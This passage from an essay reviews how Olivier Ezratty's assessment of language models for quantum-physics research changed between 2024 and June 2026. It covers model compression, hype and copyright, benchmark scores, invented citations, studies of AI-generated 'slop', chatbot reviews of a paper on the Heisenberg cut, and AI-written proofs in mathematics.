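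His main example is CompactifAI, which the company Multiverse launched in November 2023 to shrink language models in this way. The aim is to save energy in training and use, and to let models run in places such as vehicles. Ezratty repeats these aims without giving measurements, and he notes that many other compression methods exist. One is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits and, despite its name, has nothing to do with quantum physics.

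This seems the more practical of the two ideas because it avoids the loading problem and needs no new hardware. It should lower the cost of each answer, but whether it lowers total consumption depends on the rebound effect.

### Hype, start-ups and copyright

Ezratty has spent years separating real progress from exaggeration in quantum computing, and in the 2024 paper he did the same for AI. He wrote that both fields had hype and doomsayers, but that quantum computers did not yet offer any computing advantage, while LLMs "actually work" and people used them widely, despite "lots of security, safety, trust and ethical issues". He worried most about these issues in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

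I think this distinction is right, but it settles less than it seems to, because a product can work while the companies selling it are worth far less than investors paid. Ezratty gives some reasons to suspect this has happened. He describes hundreds of start-ups that repackaged ChatGPT for particular uses, and OpenAI competitors, such as the French company Mistral AI, that raised hundreds of millions of dollars at valuations in the billions.

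Ezratty found that the most visible language start-ups mostly sold help with marketing, sales and company communication. Only a few seemed useful to researchers, such as Cogram for meeting notes and Genei for summaries. He concluded that the market might never serve a field as small as quantum science, and that researchers would have to build their own tools, perhaps on public supercomputers. General chatbots turned out to be more useful than this suggests, and by June 2026 he and Philippe Grangier were using Gemini, Claude and Copilot to help write and review a physics paper.

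Ezratty sides with the creators whose work AI companies used. He calls OpenAI and others "very relaxed" about intellectual property, complains that they do not always disclose their training data, and mentions the *New York Times* lawsuit. He writes that one can argue that chatbots steal from creators by reusing their work without sharing the revenue.

Ezratty's own proposal for a quantum chatbot raises a similar problem, because posting a paper on arXiv does not necessarily give others permission to reuse it. A service built on such papers might need many licences. He recognises that licensing affects which data developers should use and that publishers will have to set their terms, but he does not work out who would pay whom.

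In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling supports Ezratty's complaint about how companies obtained their data more than his complaint about revenue, though he treats the two together.

### The predicted AI winter

Ezratty wrote in early 2024 that "it is summertime in AI land", but he reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Luc Julia, a co-creator of the voice assistant Siri, were complaining about the hype around LLMs and predicting an LLM winter. Ezratty did not endorse the prediction or give a date for it.

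No such winter had come by December 2026. The models had improved enough to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, and companies were planning more data centres than some grids could supply. This does not rule out a later crash, since investors also spend heavily just before one. But anyone who avoided LLMs in 2024 because of the prediction would have missed a great deal.

LeCun makes a separate, technical criticism. He argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he could be right even if LLMs remain useful and profitable. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would try a different approach.

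### AGI and the risks of AI

Ezratty says little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and he neither defines it nor gives a date for it. In the 2024 paper he puts the term in quotation marks and adds "so called", which suggests some reservations. But he also calls ChatGPT and Bard "AI/AGI platforms", as if the label already applied to them, though he thought they could not reason.

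He has published very little on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation. None of the titles in his press list from late 2022 to September 2026 mentions either subject, though he says the list is incomplete. The "doomsayers" in his paper seem to be people who expect the technology to disappoint rather than become dangerous, since he discusses LeCun and Julia next. He does discuss more ordinary risks, such as false information, bias, lost privacy and students who stop thinking for themselves. In his June 2026 talk, the last of seven recommendations to scientists who use LLMs is "évaluer les conséquences" (assess the consequences), but he does not list any consequences there.

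## How his assessment changed between 2024 and June 2026

After finishing his long paper, Ezratty gave a series of talks on language models and quantum science. He gave part one of the first talk on 6 March at France's national quantum day in Paris (Ezratty, 2024, *Actualités quantiques de février 2024*). Part two followed on 21 May at France Quantum, a Paris gathering of more than 700 people (Ezratty, 2024, *Actualités quantiques de mai 2024*). On 29 October he spoke at a New York conference on quantum computing and AI, where most of the other speakers came from companies. He found that their views on how the two fields relate were scattered (Ezratty, 2024, *Actualités quantique d'octobre 2024*).

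In his slides for a talk in Brest on 19 June 2024, *comment l'intelligence artificielle contribue au développement de l'informatique quantique ?* (Ezratty, 2024), he sorted research tasks into what chatbots could do "now", what they might do "later" and what would be "harder". They could already supply definitions, translate, save time on code and write a simplistic review of a paper. Later they might check a paper's consistency or find what was missing from it. He listed forming a critical view of a paper and making hypotheses as "harder". He described reading the charts in papers as "not there yet".

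The Brest slides also include a silly experiment with a serious side. Ezratty asked a chatbot which sciences bear on baking a soft-centred chocolate cake, then pressed it to apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It first took Cauchy-Schwarz for a person it knew little about. After some teasing, it described the inequality correctly. For two vectors x and y:

|x · y| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖y‖

The chatbot then substituted quantities of chocolate and eggs into the inequality and, through faulty algebra, concluded that the amount of eggs cannot exceed the amount of chocolate. The inequality has nothing to do with cake, and when single numbers replace the vectors, its two sides are always equal, so it puts no limit on the eggs.

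### From a bachelor's degree to an early PhD

On 4 June 2026, at a scientific day in honour of Philippe Grangier, Ezratty described using chatbots for some of the work he had called "harder" two years earlier. Université Paris-Saclay's *Journée scientifique* (2026) lists AI and scientific practice among the day's topics.

In his slides, Ezratty compares the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, with a 1981 conference associated with Richard Feynman's idea of a quantum simulator. ChatGPT came 66 years after Dartmouth. By 2026 only 45 years had passed since the 1981 conference, so he gives quantum computing another 21 years to reach its "instant GPT". He had found ChatGPT 3.5 underwhelming, but he now used ChatGPT as the standard for a technological breakthrough.

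He then goes through his work with Grangier year by year. He gives no degree level for 2023, when they tried the rubidium question, diagrams, policy memos and an explanation of Shor's algorithm "à la Trump". For 2024 he rates the chatbots at the level of a "licence", the French bachelor's degree. The tasks that year included Python code, automatic podcasts, reading charts, and comparing other interpretations of quantum mechanics with CSM (contexts, systems and modalities), which Grangier developed with the physicist Alexia Auffèves.

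Ezratty rates the chatbots at "master" level for 2025. The uses he lists are testing conjectures, putting his book into the typesetting system LaTeX, and exploring Lieb-Robinson bounds, which limit how fast an influence can spread through a quantum system. He also notes the "premiers raisonnements" (first reasoning). For 2026 he rates them "early-PhD" and lists advanced reasoning, monographs on particular topics, reviews of papers, and reviews of those reviews.

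The scale is based on what two experienced users chose to ask for, not on a standard test, so it reflects both better models and more ambitious requests. His Brest table is a better guide to the change because he wrote it before he knew the outcome. In Brest he also listed testing conjectures among the ways chatbots could help researchers be creative, and by 2025 he was using them for that. His use doesn't prove that they do it well, but he evidently found it worth the time.

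Ezratty also shows scores on standard tests, which he had Gemini compile in April and updated two days before the talk. The tests include one with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and one with 120 new visual puzzles from a challenge by the AI researcher François Chollet. Another has 448 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which David Rein and colleagues (2023) designed in *GPQA* to be hard to answer with a web search. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject scored 65%, skilled people from other fields scored 34% with web access, and GPT-4 scored 39%. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on 198 of the questions.

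OpenAI's o1 had already outscored human experts on that subset in September 2024, the same year Ezratty placed chatbots at bachelor's level. His scale therefore seems to measure something harder, such as the ability to sustain a long piece of work without multiple-choice answers to pick from.

### From hallucinations to errors

Ezratty also changed his word for the chatbots' failures. On one slide he replaces "hallucinations" with "erreurs" (errors), jokingly marking the wording as a trademark of Alain Aspect, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. In his 2024 paper, he had used "hallucination" for nearly any wrong answer. He now distinguishes invented papers, theories, facts or data from cases where the user disagrees with the model. He compares these cases to disagreeing with a specialist, a student or a colleague, and adds that the model "corrige ou pas" (corrects itself or doesn't).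 He presents this as a change over three years.

The distinction is useful, partly because it allows for the user being wrong. But a correction after an objection is weak evidence of anything, since Bard gave up the right answer about rubidium when challenged. Many errors also go undisputed because the user never notices them. Such errors may become more common as chatbots take on work that users could not easily do alone.

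Invented references remain a problem, although Ezratty calls them avoidable. His four remedies are asking the model to verify its references, checking them by hand, checking them with a program, and using Claude Pro, a paid version of Anthropic's chatbot. The program is the most promising for a long bibliography. It can look up each reference in a publication database and compare the title, authors, journal and year. It needs to compare all four, since Bard's false 2001 article had the right authors, journal and year. Asking the model helps mainly if it then searches for the papers, and a better chatbot will still make some errors that the user has to find. Someone also has to read each paper to see whether it supports the claim.

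Authors do not always do this. GPTZero, the company whose detector Ezratty used on his students' memos, reported in January 2026 that it had found about 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero sells citation checks, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. If AI researchers miss invented citations, physicists probably do too.

### Slop in papers and talks

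Ezratty translates "slop", low-quality text or images produced in bulk with AI, as "bouillie" (mush) and also with a cruder word. His examples include a student's work from April 2024 and a picture that Microsoft's Copilot made a week before the talk. The studies he cites mostly measure the spread of chatbots' style, which is a milder problem than slop.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 14 million biomedical abstracts. They used earlier years to predict how often each word should appear in 2024 and looked for words far above the trend. "Delves" was more than 25 times as common as expected. If more abstracts than expected contain at least one such word, language models were probably used on at least the extra ones, plus an unknown number that contain none of the words. They estimated that at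 least 10% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model, and raised this to 13.5% in the version published in July 2025.

In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2024) put the share at about 35% for computer science abstracts on arXiv, using text revised by GPT-3.5 as their standard of comparison. Both percentages count a French physicist who has ChatGPT correct the English in a good abstract the same as someone who has it write a worthless one, so neither measures the share of slop.

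Ezratty calls the effect on speech an "indirect consequence". In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied about 280,000 academic YouTube videos and found that words ChatGPT favours became more common after its release. Some speakers may have read out text that ChatGPT wrote, so the increase does not prove that speakers had picked up its vocabulary.

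In *Antislop* (2025), Samuel Paech and colleagues tried to remove the style typical of language models. They found patterns that were over 1,000 times more common in models' output than in human writing. When a model produces a listed phrase, their software backs up and makes it choose another. This should make the text more pleasant to read, but it doesn't make the content more accurate. It would also make machine-written papers harder to count.

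### Chatbots reviewing a physics paper

The most detailed case in Ezratty's slides is a paper that Grangier wrote with Gemini's help. It concerns the Heisenberg cut, the boundary between a quantum system and the apparatus that measures it. The slides call it the "ITP" paper. The abbreviation presumably stands for infinite tensor products, which Mathias Van Den Bossche and Grangier had used to describe the boundary in *Contextual unification of classical and quantum physics* (2023).

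A tensor product combines the states of separate particles. Take two states of one particle that are almost the same, with an overlap of 0.99 (1 would mean identical). If 1,000 particles are all in one state or all in the other, the overlap between the two combined states is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

With infinitely many particles, the overlap is zero, and no operation on a finite number of them can turn one combined state into the other. Van Den Bossche and Grangier use this separation to explain why large objects behave classically. But real instruments have a finite number of particles, so a reviewer must judge both the mathematics and whether the infinite case fairly describes an instrument.

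Grangier had Claude review the draft. Ezratty obtained several reviews from Copilot, which he notes is based on ChatGPT, and Grangier had Claude review those. Someone identified in the slides only as Franck then suggested that Ezratty ask for one review recommending acceptance and another recommending rejection. Ezratty also collected reviews from Claude, Copilot and Gemini and asked Claude to evaluate them. Further slides cover a synthesis of the reviews, a model's self-criticism and an analysis of errors in reasoning. Grangier revised the paper and asked some mathematicians for their opinion, but they did not reply. According to the slides, the story continues with updates and an evaluation using a model from the French company Mistral.

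A loop like this can improve a draft. If a chatbot objects that a step assumes what it is meant to prove, Grangier can check the step and decide. Franck's suggestion is also good. If a chatbot argues equally well for acceptance and rejection, its overall verdict isn't useful, so the authors have only its individual objections to check.

Agreement between the chatbots is much weaker evidence. If each of three reviewers misses a particular error 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) when their failures are independent, but 30% of the time when they share the same blind spot. Chatbots learn from much of the same literature, so the true figure is probably in between, and there is no obvious way to estimate it for a paper this unusual.

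Claude was also judging a set of reviews that included one of its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries of news articles, the more it tended to favour them.

Without an outside check, Grangier and Ezratty can learn only that several chatbots have run out of convincing objections, which does not show that the proof is correct. The mathematicians could have helped check it, and so could a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Lean could not settle whether an infinite system is a good model of a measuring instrument.

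### Claude's table of reasoning types

Ezratty's table of what language models can and cannot do in reasoning is Claude's work, dated 3 May and 2 June 2026. Translated and shortened, it reads:

| Type of reasoning | What it involves | Main weakness | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | Carrying a relation from one case to another | Visual and spatial tasks | Strong (in text) |
| Deductive | Applying rules to reach a conclusion | About 20% drop with counterfactual inputs | Medium |
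| Abductive | Finding the best explanation | Bias towards the most frequent hypothesis | Weak to medium |
| Counterfactual | Reasoning from a premise contrary to fact | Conflict between the prompt and learned knowledge | Weak |
| Causal | Working out what caused what | Bias from the order of events | Weak |
| Long sequences | Planning over many steps | Accumulating errors, no overall plan | Weak |
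| Inductive | Finding a general rule from examples | Noise and unfamiliar data | Fragile |
| Multi-step symbolic | Manipulating numbers or symbols in several steps | Up to 65% drop after minor changes | Very fragile |
| Robustness to framing | Giving the same answer to a reworded question | Wording, order and anchoring | Very weak |

Several of the studies behind these ratings tested models that were old by June 2026. The 65% figure matches a result in *GSM-Symbolic* by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), which Ezratty cites on another slide. Mirzadeh's team added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small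 Microsoft model, but by only 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The figure in the table is the worst case, which was a poor guide to the best models even in 2024.

Claude rates deduction above induction in the table, but another study that Ezratty cites beside it suggests that induction was the stronger skill in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Kewei Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave the two models problems such as addition in base 9, where 76 + 14 = 101. The models were often near perfect at working out a rule from examples, provided that a separate program then applied it. They did worse when they had to apply a given rule themselves. Reinforcement learning has since improved deduction and may have reversed the order, but finding out would require testing both skills in current models.

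### Lemmas and theorems

Ezratty also quotes Claude's assessment, dated 3 May 2026, of a paper involving the mathematician Terence Tao. Claude wrote that AI had helped with one limited sub-problem, in an area its training covered well, and that people had done the rest. It concluded that language models could be good collaborators on lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a larger one, "mais pas encore sur la stratégie d'un théorème" (but not yet on the strategy of a theorem).

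Ezratty made a related point in his own words the day before the talk, in *Actualités quantiques de mai 2026* (Ezratty, 2026). An AI from Nvidia and the University of Innsbruck had rediscovered the quantum Fourier transform, a component of Shor's algorithm, for a few qubits. He objected that it had not found the circuit's repeating structure, which people use to extend the circuit to any number of qubits, and he called the method brute force. But the AI was a diffusion model, which produces a circuit by gradually removing noise, so the case is weak evidence about reasoning in Claude or ChatGPT.

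Claude's verdict on strategy was out of date within seven months. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers much as the determinant is. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d):

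determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of a table with n rows are both sums of n! products, which is more than two billion billion when n is 20. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only about n³ steps. The two new proofs, both of which have versions in Lean, show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. To prove this, a model has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of, which requires a strategy for the whole theorem.

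Some of Claude's ratings could still be right, because they concern how reliably a model reasons, and an unreliable model can still prove a theorem if it produces one correct proof. A model that can plan a long proof may still make elementary mistakes. A proof checker can catch those mistakes in mathematics, but it can't check the physical claims that a paper like Grangier's also makes.

### Seven rules for scientists

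Ezratty closes the talk with seven rules for a scientific attitude to language models:

1. Be curious and experiment.
2. Ask lots of questions.
3. Run A/B tests against humans.
4. Understand how the models work.
5. Test their limits, "dynamiquement" (dynamically).
6. Guard against intellectual laziness.
7. Assess the consequences.

In Brest, he had told users to define their profile, learn prompt engineering and check the facts. That advice was about getting a good answer, whereas most of the new rules are about investigating the model. Fact-checking no longer has its own rule, which is a pity given the trouble with references. He kept using chatbots for technical comparisons after the talk. While criticising the start-up SaxonQ in *Actualités quantiques d'août 2026*, Ezratty (2026) used Gemini to compare the quality of photons from different sources.

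The fifth rule is easy to justify from his own slides, where he updated benchmark scores that were less than two months old. The third rule would be the most useful for his yearly scale. To test whether "early-PhD" was a fair description, he could give the same unpublished papers to chatbots and human referees, hide who wrote each review, and have specialists count the real errors identified in each review.
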